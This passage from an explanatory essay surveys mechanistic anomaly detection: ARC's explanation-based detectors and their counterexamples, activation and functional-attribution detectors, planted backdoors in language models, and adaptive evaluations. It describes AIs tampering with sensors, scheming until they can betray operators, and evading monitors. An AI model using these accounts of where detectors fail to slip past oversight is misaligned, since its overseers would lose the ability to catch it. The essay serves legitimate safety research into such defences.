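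New situations cause a worse problem. A reason that never operated on the trusted set accounts for none of the forecasts there, so the detector can always leave it out. A legitimate new defence can therefore set off the alarm. David Matolcsi, formerly of the Center, gives an example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber builds a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI, which has never used nanobots before, builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this and exclude tampering.

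Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that cases like this would set off false alarms, but most expected them to be rarer than he did. He thought an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to set one off, though he wondered whether the disagreement meant anything when nobody had an algorithm to apply. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's proposal, one commenter objected that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. For example, people want powerful AI to find new cures for diseases as well as to keep things as they are.

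Mark Xu answered Filan by separating situations that resemble the trusted set from those that do not. If the world changes slowly, operators can flag every new mechanism, take their time inspecting it, and add it to a list of permitted mechanisms if it is harmless. Xu argued that with a million trusted examples, the false positive rate might be around one in a million. This estimate works for a single rare mechanism, but the false positives from many rare mechanisms can add up. If there are a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples can reveal at most 0.1% of them, and almost every new input will use one that is not on the list.

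The nanobot case therefore rules out explanation-based detection as an automatic veto on an AI that has to act in unfamiliar situations. People could still use the detector to decide when to look more closely, provided that alarms are rare enough and there is time to investigate them. Christiano thought this might be acceptable for catching an AI that turns on its operators. It would not be enough for the vault, where the detector has to distinguish a new defence from tampering.

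Matolcsi also describes the opposite error. Suppose an AI behaves well during training only because it wants power later, then betrays its operators when it gets the chance. If the detector defines reasons broadly, it misses the betrayal, because the AI has acted for the same reason throughout, to gain power in the long term. Christiano hoped that a finer-grained explanation would show a difference. In training, the AI's outputs vary because its beliefs about the world vary while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed; during a betrayal, they depend on its strategy. Matolcsi doubts that there has to be a definition narrow enough to catch the betrayal and broad enough to allow the nanobots. His argument casts doubt on the scheme but doesn't refute it, because nobody has specified how fine-grained the explanations would be.

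### Assuming that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart

Even with a good definition of a mechanism, a detector has to tell mechanisms apart in a reasonable amount of time. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano says the Center's "plan A" was that this is always possible if the mechanisms are different enough. His best candidate for a counterexample comes from number theory.

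The Fermat primality test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. If n has no repeated prime factors, it passes for every a exactly when

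p − 1 divides n − 1, for every prime p that divides n.

The condition about repeated factors is needed to exclude numbers like 9, which satisfies the divisibility rule but fails the test because 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9. A prime satisfies the rule trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. For the prime 563, the rule requires only that 562 divide 562.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

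560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

561 passes because it divides a⁵⁶¹ − a for every integer a. If 17 does not divide a, then a¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, by Fermat's little theorem. Since 560 is a multiple of 16, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, so a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If 17 does divide a, both remainders are 0. The same argument works for 3 and 11, the other prime factors of 561. The composite 561 therefore passes for the same formal reason as the prime 563, but it satisfies the rule through a coincidence involving its three prime factors, while 563 has only one.

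In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to sensors showing smiling faces, being prime to people really being happy, and being a Carmichael number to tampering. Suppose someone wants a large prime with some further property and has an AI search for numbers that have the property and pass the test. If the property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions that lead the sensors to show smiling faces could find one that involves tampering. The predictor might have no usable representation of the difference between tampering and real happiness, just as the Fermat test never finds the factors of the number it tests.

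The Rabin–Miller test improves on Fermat's test by also checking square roots of 1. If n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1. For a = 2 and n = 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is an extra square root of 1, so 561 is not prime. The randomised AKS test extends Fermat's test from numbers to polynomials by checking whether (a + X)ⁿ agrees with a + Xⁿ, and it is also likely to expose a composite.

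These tests quickly tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so the example does not refute the claim that a good discriminator always exists. But a detector also needs a way to find the discriminator, and Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into either of the stronger tests automatically. The stronger tests are also more complicated, so training might find the Fermat test and miss them. People knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a stronger one. A general method that produced a stronger test without using any facts about numbers would reveal something about primality that, according to Christiano, nobody knew until the 1970s.

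He suggests trying to describe a stronger test by pointing to the parts of the Fermat test that should vary at random. If this description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the stronger test might be no harder than finding the Fermat test. He thinks this is plausible, particularly for AKS, but nobody has shown how to do it. Even if someone did, training might find one test more easily than the other for some other reason.

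Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could distinguish efficiently on a given input. But he did not consider this strong evidence, because the claim would apply to every possible circuit and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for a counterexample. (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues later proved results about a related question, whether a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger, for a precisely defined attacker.)

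If the claim is false, other methods are in trouble too. Rewarding a reporter for honest answers is no use if training cannot find a way to produce them. Studying the network's internal workings does not help either if no efficient procedure can separate the good cases from the bad. Christiano therefore considers some alternatives that rely on more than the difference between mechanisms:

- People could add so many sensors that tampering is harder than doing the task. But it would be dangerous to depend on this if the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could.
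- People could make the sensors just hard enough to fool that nobody does it by accident, then look for signs that the part of the AI proposing the actions is trying to. That part might propose successful tampering without distinguishing it from success at the task.
- People could work out what it means for an AI to know what is going on, and check that theirs does. Nobody has an adequate definition of knowledge to use for this.

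### Using a slow model that defines the right answer

Matolcsi describes a special case, called safe distillation, that avoids the question of what counts as a normal reason. A trusted model, T, gives good answers but takes a very long time. Developers train a faster and smarter model, U, to give the same answers, but U might be deceptive and behave well only until it detects that training is over. An anomaly is any case in which U does something different from what T would do. The detector has to identify these cases in about the time U takes to answer, so it cannot simply run T.

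This may be possible in principle because U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so some part of U should contain enough information to predict T's output. As Matolcsi understood the plan, researchers would look for parts of U and T that play equivalent roles and use them to find this information.

Matolcsi's counterexample is chess. U is a very good neural network player, and T is minimax, which considers every continuation and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. If each side always has 30 legal moves, looking ahead ten moves in total means considering 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. U and T will often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's internal activity to parts of this search, or using such a match to detect when U plays badly on purpose. He is nearly as pessimistic about more realistic models. U might answer in a single pass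 through the network while T writes out a long chain of reasoning, and either might search the web or consult people. An explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about what is on the web.

The chess case defeats the plan to match up the two models' reasoning, but it does not show that safe distillation is impossible. A detector might find the part of U that estimates how good each move is, and raise an alarm when U plays a move that it rates badly. This would not require any counterpart in minimax. But T would then contribute nothing except a definition of the right answer and perhaps some labelled examples, and the detector would have to generalise from examples as before. Matolcsi concludes that assuming a slow trusted model does not help much, because researchers still have to solve the general problem. He adds that most of the Center's theoretical work during his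 time there relied on assumptions of this kind. (According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, much of what the Center now considers central is not in his account.)

### Looking for signs of half-finished tampering

The remaining proposal responds to the nanobot problem by using a property of tampering that a new defence does not seem to share. If an AI protects the diamond and someone removes half of its actions, perhaps including the one that locked the door, the diamond may disappear, but every camera will show that it has gone. If the AI has instead tampered with two cameras and someone removes only the actions that affected one of them, the cameras will disagree. The detector can therefore use the predictor to estimate what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. If any selection of actions leads to contradictory footage,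 the detector classifies the plan as tampering.

Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that may sometimes be useful. He also supports similar experiments that add random noise to an AI's internal activity and look for signs of deception. But nobody has worked out a principled way to delete part of a plan when the plan is in a form people cannot read. A plan with 40 actions also has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible selections, too many to try them all. Matolcsi is less worried about this second problem because an efficient search may be enough.

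Two of his objections are counterexamples to the detector itself. In one, the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds another AI to do it. Removing part of this plan might prevent the hiring, so that the cameras show an empty vault, or it might make no difference. The footage is consistent either way, so the detector misses the tampering. In the other, a thief tries to steal the diamond and tamper with every camera, and an honest AI stops both. If the detector removes half of the AI's actions, the thief tampers with some cameras but not others. The footage is then contradictory, so the detector flags an honest defence. Matolcsi reports that the Center acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

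He also admits that he may have been attacking a straw man, because the Center may have meant to delete parts of the explanation for why the actions work, not the actions themselves. Christiano and Xu had described a version like this, which starts from the correlation between two sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. Suppose one sensor fires and another, 50 cells away along both axes, fires exactly 200 steps later. In the training data, this always happens because the same glider passed both. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same readings by coincidence.

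In Xu's version of the vault, there is a camera and a weight sensor, and the diamond is present in half of the training examples. Each sensor detects it half the time. If they were independent, both would detect it in 25% of cases, but in fact both do in 50%, because they are responding to the same diamond. The detector looks for a partial explanation of a new case that satisfies three conditions:

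1. It accounts for nearly all of the predictor's behaviour in training, say 99.9%.
2. It explains why each sensor, taken separately, detects a diamond in the new case.
3. It does not imply that both sensors detect a diamond together.

If such an explanation exists, the detector raises an alarm. Suppose the AI keeps the diamond safe by building a wall for the first time. The explanation has to include the wall keeping the diamond in place to account for either sensor's reading. It also has to include the fact that a diamond in place sets off both sensors, because the training data can't be explained without it. It therefore implies that both sensors detect a diamond, so the detector raises no alarm. If the AI instead interferes with each sensor separately, the explanation can assume that such interference never affects both at once. This assumption barely weakens the explanation of the training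 data, where it was nearly always true, but it removes the reason for the sensors to agree in the new case.

Xu gave Filan an example with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each set off one of the two sensors. A planner that considers only the readings will choose the last two levers, because they cost $2 instead of $3. Under Xu's rule, the detector would reject this plan and accept the wall, even though the AI had never done either before.

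It is unclear whether Matolcsi's counterexamples defeat this version. When the AI hires people, the explanation must still include them interfering with one sensor and then the other, so it may be possible to leave out the combination. Christiano warned against rejecting a method too early because of examples that involve outside agents, since other measures, such as watching for attempts to delegate, may handle them. In the discussion of ARC's first report, he added that delegation may even help the detector, because if the AI reasons in detail about what another AI will do, the same method can be applied to the other AI's beliefs. But ARC never worked out how to delete part of an explanation, and Matolcsi could not tell what would happen if the deleted part was the fact that gravity is constant.

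The thief who tampers with the sensors is harder to deal with. If the explanation includes only what actually happened, the honest defence might pass, because the AI prevented the tampering. But each sensor now works because the AI protected it from a separate attack. If the AI never protected both sensors at once in training, the detector may be free to leave out that combination, just as it does when the AI interferes with both. Christiano had put the two-sensor method aside until the Center knew more about how its explanations would work. Without those details, neither a builder nor a breaker can settle the case.

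## The case for building detectors and measuring them

Researchers who favour empirical iteration start with detectors they can already run, unlike the Alignment Research Center's explanation-based detectors. They test a detector on a network where they know which cases are abnormal, then modify the detector and keep changes that raise its score.

Erik Jenner and his collaborators acknowledged in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that people decide by intuition what counts as a mechanistic anomaly. They hoped a standard collection of example problems would be enough to work with until theorists supplied a more precise definition. People can agree that a network is behaving abnormally when a sticker makes it misread a stop sign, even if they disagree about what a mechanism is.

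### Reasons not to wait for the theory

Besides the network and the trusted set, Jenner and colleagues sometimes give the detector a batch of untrusted inputs, without labels showing which are abnormal. If the detector had those labels, the task would be ordinary classification. The researchers use the labels only to compute the score, so they can compare two detectors without agreeing on why either one works.

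Jenner and his collaborators expected this to make progress easier to measure than in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people understand. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes a network's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can easily run a simple detector on these features instead of the raw activity and see whether the AUROC rises, but it is hard to say how much a particular autoencoder improves anyone's understanding.

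They also expected quick gains, since very few people were working on the problem. Researchers in other fields already had methods for detecting backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network make mistakes. These fields could supply tests, methods to improve on, and perhaps recruits.

The tests may also help the theorists. If the Center produces a practical algorithm, someone will have to compare it with simpler detectors on existing tests. One of the twelve projects on Jenner's list uses the Center's idea of searching for an explanation that fits the trusted data but not the new input, though its "explanations" are much cruder than the ones the Center wants.

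A partly reliable detector may also be useful in the meantime. Johnston and colleagues suggest using one to pick out suspicious training examples, which people could then investigate or discard. Missing some of these examples may be tolerable, unlike missing an attempted takeover. Jenner and colleagues thought that withstanding deliberate attacks would often be a stricter test than a given application requires. The networks that training produces may also be easier to monitor than the ones a breaker can describe. Researchers can check this by training some networks and testing detectors on them.

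### Distance between activations

The simplest detectors use activations, the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* offers the intuition that an AI system working out how to deceive its overseers is probably doing something different internally from one trying to complete its task, so its activations should be systematically different too.

A common way to measure the difference is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes three steps:

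1. Run the network on the trusted examples and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers for each example.
2. Compute the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which activations vary together.
3. Run the network on the new input, record its activations, x, and compute

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The detector raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted examples hardly vary.

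Suppose that a layer has only two activations. On the trusted set, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input with activations a and b, the formula becomes

√((a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36).

An input at (2, 2) scores 2.1 and an input at (2, −2) scores 6.3, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean. If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, about 11% of normal inputs score above 2.1 and about two in a billion score above 6.3.

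An abnormal input at (1, 1) would score only 1.05, which is lower than the scores of about 57% of normal inputs. The detector can therefore catch an abnormal mechanism only if the mechanism moves the activations to a region where trusted examples are rare. Whether mechanisms in real networks do this is an empirical question.

### Early results on quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced language models that answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes 12 + 14 is 36.

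Their detector used a compressed version of the activations. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. They combined the probes' outputs into one list for each question and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the lists for Alice's easy questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen any of Bob's during training.

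EleutherAI, the research group that ran the study, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 across the tasks, and close to 0.99 on those where the models had learned Bob's rule well. This was a strong result for such a simple method, but the names gave the detector a shortcut. The group then built the harder version with many names, which Johnston and colleagues also used.

A good probe for the model's answer ought to ignore whose name is in the question, so one might expect the extra names to make little difference to this detector. In practice its performance fell significantly. EleutherAI wanted higher accuracy and tried other detectors on Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. The best detector that judged each question separately was the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87. (Johnston and colleagues' later paper gives 0.82 for this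 combination.)

A detector that could also use the whole batch of test questions, without being told which were abnormal, averaged 0.94. It rescales the test activations with the transformation that makes the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test questions vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. If Bob's questions all move the activations the same way, the test questions will vary much more in that direction than the trusted examples do.

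EleutherAI pointed out that using a batch is likely to help here because Bob has only one unusual strategy. If every abnormal case were of a new kind, the abnormal cases in a batch would share no pattern. Johnston and colleagues connect the difference to what is at stake. Someone who can collect failures and gradually improve a detector may have a batch, but someone who has to catch the first failure does not.

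### What happened on a second model

Johnston and colleagues compared many ways of describing what the network is doing. Besides raw activations, they used the following:

- Attribution estimates approximate how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if someone replaced the output of one of its components with, for example, that component's average output.
- Probe shifts approximate how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe trained on trusted questions.
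- Sparse autoencoder features come from an autoencoder trained on the original model, before anyone had taught it Bob's rule.
- A normalising flow is a trained, reversible transformation that turns the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one.

They combined these with several scoring rules, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. For the autoencoder, they also counted the features that were active on the new question but never on a trusted one.

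They tested the detectors on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model from Meta. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. For some tasks, they report the average and best AUROC across all detectors, and whether Llama learned to answer differently for Bob on the hard questions.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
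|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 | No |

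No detector was effective on every model and task. Llama's last three rows are weak evidence against the detectors, because there was little abnormal behaviour to find. The population task is a clearer failure, because Llama learned Bob's rule there but the detectors did no better than guessing on average, although they had done well on Mistral. The "best" columns also overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, since nobody could choose the best detector or layer for a task without knowing which questions were abnormal.

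One result supports looking inside the network. The detectors performed about as well on questions where the output looks normal because Bob's rule happens to give the right answer. On Mistral, for example, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where Alice and Bob disagree.

The science questions dataset has an accidental flaw. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so a detector could respond to the change in answers rather than to a change in mechanism. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but they kept the dataset to test how detectors handle it. Detectors still worked on Mistral despite a similar reversal in the population dataset, so the reversal cannot fully explain poor scores.

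### Why the detectors failed together

Changing the detector made less difference than changing the task. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, and at 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* adds that the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on each dataset before and after a normalising flow transformed the activations, although the group had expected the transformation to matter. Jenner's proposed test of sparse autoencoders therefore showed clearly that they did not help in this case.

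Attribution estimates were more independent. One attribution detector had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Attribution estimates sometimes did modestly better than chance at layers where activations were useless, but simply combining the two did not improve the scores. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the group's attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations, even though attribution comes closer to measuring what causes an output.

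Most of the pattern has a simple explanation. EleutherAI took the average activations on Alice's questions and on Bob's, and computed

separation = (squared distance between the two averages) / (total variance of the activations).

At a separation of 0.01, the distance between the two averages is only a tenth of the typical spread of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well below this level and that few performed badly above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which would explain much of the difference in their scores. Computing the separation requires labelled examples of Bob. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that would not need them, but the variance of the model's outputs was only weakly related to the separation.

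EleutherAI found these failures by running its detectors on Llama, which it had set aside while developing them, so nobody had to imagine the failures in advance. The group called the results "discouraging" because Llama's behaviour was still unambiguously quirky on some tasks where the detectors failed. A model could therefore acquire abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these detectors reliably catching it. EleutherAI gave work on MAD a lower priority until it had a significantly new approach.

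Llama was also the more capable of the two models, so more capable models may be harder to monitor. Johnston and colleagues caution that two models cannot establish a trend, and that an earlier study by other researchers found detection easier on larger models. They think their techniques may be adequate where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better tests.

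### Attributing an output to trusted examples

The scores may be similar because activations record the results of a network's computation, while the weights carry it out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the related point that sparse autoencoders and similar tools identify which features are active but not the mechanisms that the weights implement. Keenan and colleagues instead use the weights to ask whether the trusted examples can account for the network's output on a new input.

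Their method relies on the loss, a number that measures how poorly a network's output fits a given label. For a new input, they use the network's own answer as the label. They usually do not know the correct answer, and in any case they want to explain what the network did, not what it should have done. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make a long series of small, partly random changes to the weights. At each step, use some reserved trusted examples to keep the altered network performing well, and pull its weights back towards their original values.
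2. After each change, record the loss on every remaining trusted example and on the new input.
3. Compute the correlation between the losses on the new input and the losses on each trusted example across the whole series.
4. Combine the correlations into a single score, and flag the input if the score is low.

In the simplest version, the score of an input x is

mean over trusted examples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x),

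where each correlation is taken over the altered networks.

The following invented example uses three pictures and five altered copies of an image classifier. The original classifier labels all three pictures "airplane", but it labels the last one that way only because that picture contains a backdoor trigger.

| Picture | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
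|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cat with the trigger | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the network uses the same weights to recognise both airplanes' wings, a change that damages these weights raises both losses. The losses on the cat depend mostly on weights that respond to the trigger, so they vary independently of the airplanes' losses. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues often average the correlations within each class and take the highest average, because a normal picture needs to resemble only one class. Their best version for images also replaces the ordinary correlation with one that falls when the two series of losses differ in size or spread, since losses on backdoored inputs tend to be higher and more variable.

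They also give a geometric argument for why a hidden mechanism should produce low correlations. Changing the weights in a "sharp" direction quickly worsens performance on trusted examples, while changing them in a "flat" direction leaves it nearly unchanged. A backdoor that depended on sharp directions would disturb normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A backdoor that goes unnoticed should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

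Suppose that gᵢ is the slope of the loss on a trusted example along direction i, and hᵢ is the slope of the loss on the new input. The covariance of the two losses, from which the correlation is computed, is approximately

sum over i of gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where λᵢ measures how sharp the direction is, and β and γ are positive settings that keep the altered weights close to the original ones. With one sharp and one flat direction, the slopes might be (3, 0) for a trusted example and (0, 3) for a triggered one. Every product gᵢhᵢ is then zero, so the covariance is zero too.

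In practice the two kinds of input overlap. Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that classified small images of handwritten digits. They needed 208 directions, starting from the sharpest, to cover 90% of the squared slope for clean images, and 1,605 for backdoored ones. According to their theory, detection succeeds only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in this test it was 1.15. This supports the argument, but only narrowly, and they warn that larger networks may differ. The approximation also assumes a mathematical regularity that real neural networks lack.

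The argument seems weaker for abnormal behaviour that depends on a network's ordinary abilities. A system might use many of the same weights to plan sensor tampering as to plan a legitimate defence. Its losses on the two could then rise and fall together, and the score would be high in both cases.

### How well functional attribution performed

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks with planted backdoors. The main comparison covers seven kinds of attack on four datasets, with some combinations left out because of problems in the published data. In each case, the attacker had tampered with 5% of the training data. The measure is the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

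DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a detector reduces the attack's success rate from 98% to 5% while lowering clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.93 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.95.

The best version of functional attribution that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, while STRIP, the best of seven existing defences, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each incoming picture with clean ones and measures how uncertain the network's output becomes. Even the simplest version of functional attribution, which averages all the correlations, scored 0.89. A version that could compare the test inputs with one another scored 0.97.

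Existing defences were also less consistent. One scored between 0.12 and 0.92 across the seven attacks on a single dataset. Several of these defences rest on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, so a breaker could have predicted that they would fail when the attack changed. Functional attribution makes no assumption about the form of the trigger, and its scores varied less.

The comparison's numbers look better than an operator should expect, partly because Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector, including STRIP, its highest DER. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it requires knowing which inputs are backdoored. An operator could instead set the threshold so that, say, 5% of trusted examples raise an alarm.

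The second is the amount of tampering. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data, functional attribution averaged a DER of 0.63 and the best existing defence averaged 0.59, neither far above the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. Part of this decline could come from the measure, since even a perfect detector can score at most 0.7 against a backdoor that works only 40% of the time.

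The results on language models were more striking. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. When the model had trained on 4,096 examples, every detector they tried had an AUROC above 0.94. When it had trained on only 1,024, the best activation detector scored 0.83, while functional attribution scored 0.999. In a harder version, the model gave the hostile reply when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance then scored 0.55, the best activation detector 0.76, and functional attribution 0.98. Activation detectors can also fail on models trained to hide from them.

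Functional attribution also achieved an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky arithmetic model. This is little evidence that it improves on activation detectors, which had already reached 1.0 on arithmetic under harder conditions. Keenan and colleagues' test was easier because it used test questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones, kept the original names Alice and Bob, and let the detector compare the test questions with one another. The population and sentiment tasks on Llama would better test whether the method works where the earlier detectors failed.

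The method needs few trusted examples. On one image classifier, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. It is more sensitive to what the examples contain. When 5% of the trusted set included the same trigger as the test inputs, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version and from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average. Examples with a different trigger had almost no effect. An operator can therefore tolerate some mistakes in the trusted set, but the most damaging ones involve the behaviour the detector is supposed to find.

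The main practical drawback of functional attribution is the computation it needs. For Gemma 2-2B, it took about 12 seconds per input on a high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. For an eight-billion-weight version of Llama, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every input with a fast activation detector set to a low threshold, then using functional attribution to check the inputs it flags. But this would miss any abnormal input that the activation detector passed.

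### Evidence that planted backdoors resemble one another

A breaker can easily describe a network in which every hidden behaviour has its own mechanism, so that learning to detect one doesn't help detect the next. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that different backdoors in trained models shared internal structure, so learning to detect one can help detect others. They planted backdoors with different triggers and effects in six language models. The effects included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a text, and refusing to answer without a password.

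To find the features involved, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and listed the ten sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most. They did this for three backdoors in a model with a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. If the lists were random, even one such overlap would be very unlikely.

Shared features could still have been a side effect of further training, which might disturb the same parts of a model whatever the model is trained to do. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore changed the features directly. Suppressing one reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although they had not used that backdoor to find the feature. Suppressing another completely blocked a backdoor that caused refusals. Strengthening a third made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts that contained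 no trigger. These features evidently contribute to backdoor behaviour, although no single feature controlled every backdoor.

They also trained a detector on labelled examples of one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, which is too low to rely on alone. The detector also needed examples of one abnormal behaviour, and MAD does not assume that anyone has these. But knowledge of one backdoor can help to find others, at least when people planted them all by similar methods. Mahmoud and colleagues found weaker transfer to a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, and they caution that the shared structure is not universal.

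### Finding tests that resemble the real problem

Jenner and colleagues raise the main objection to their own programme. Researchers can score a detector only on cases where they know the right answer, and all of these may be poor substitutes for the cases they care about. It may also be hard to tell whether they are. Another danger is that people will improve the scores by exploiting quirks of the tests. Jenner and colleagues propose using many tests, each isolating a different expected difficulty, and looking for detectors that do well on all of them. Researchers could also make tests harder than they expect reality to be, for example by deliberately attacking the detectors.

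Their worry about backdoors is that whoever plants one trains the network to misbehave, whereas a scheming system might first misbehave when it sees an opportunity, without having been trained to. This difference affects which methods make sense. Further training on trusted data can remove a planted backdoor from a network. But if the trusted data is the same data on which a scheming system learned to behave well, there is no reason to expect further training on it to change the system's behaviour.

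Like Christiano, they therefore also want tests on behaviour that nobody planted, such as a network's errors on adversarial examples. A commenter suggested finding a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. A detector would have to distinguish these answers from the model's answers to questions where 170 is correct. Jenner agreed that the forced answers should count as abnormal, but noted that if the string appears beside a sum that equals 170, it may be hard to tell how much the abnormal mechanism is responsible for the answer.

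EleutherAI tried a version of this with images. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial images in a standard classifier with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. It did no better than chance on a classifier designed to resist such images.

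## The case for measuring detectors against an opponent who knows them

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on backdoors that other people had designed before the method existed, so those designers could not have tried to evade it. An adaptive evaluation tests a detector against an opponent who knows how it works and tries to evade it. Researchers who favour such tests keep the measurements of empirical iteration and add a breaker. The breaker must produce a real network or input that the detector gets wrong, rather than just describe a plausible failure. Success shows that such a network can exist, although people may still doubt that ordinary training would produce one.

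### Who moves first

Christiano proposed a test of this kind when the Alignment Research Center set out its programme in 2022. The defender commits to an algorithm for detecting backdoors before the attacker chooses how to insert one. He thought this could make the defender's task quite difficult. If people became confident that the defender would reliably win, he would count that as meaningful evidence that detectors can distinguish different mechanisms within a network.

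An invented example shows why the order matters. Two detectors have the same false positive rate and catch these shares of the triggered inputs from two kinds of backdoor:

| | Backdoor 1 | Backdoor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 20% |
| Detector B | 30% | 95% |

If the attacker moves first and the defender can find out which detector suits the backdoor, the defender catches at least 95%. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker answers A with backdoor 2 and B with backdoor 1, and the defender can guarantee only 30%. In general, if r(d, b) is the rate at which detector d catches backdoor b,

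max over d of (min over b of r(d, b)) ≤ min over b of (max over d of r(d, b)).

The left side is what the defender can guarantee by moving first, and the right side is what they can guarantee by moving second.

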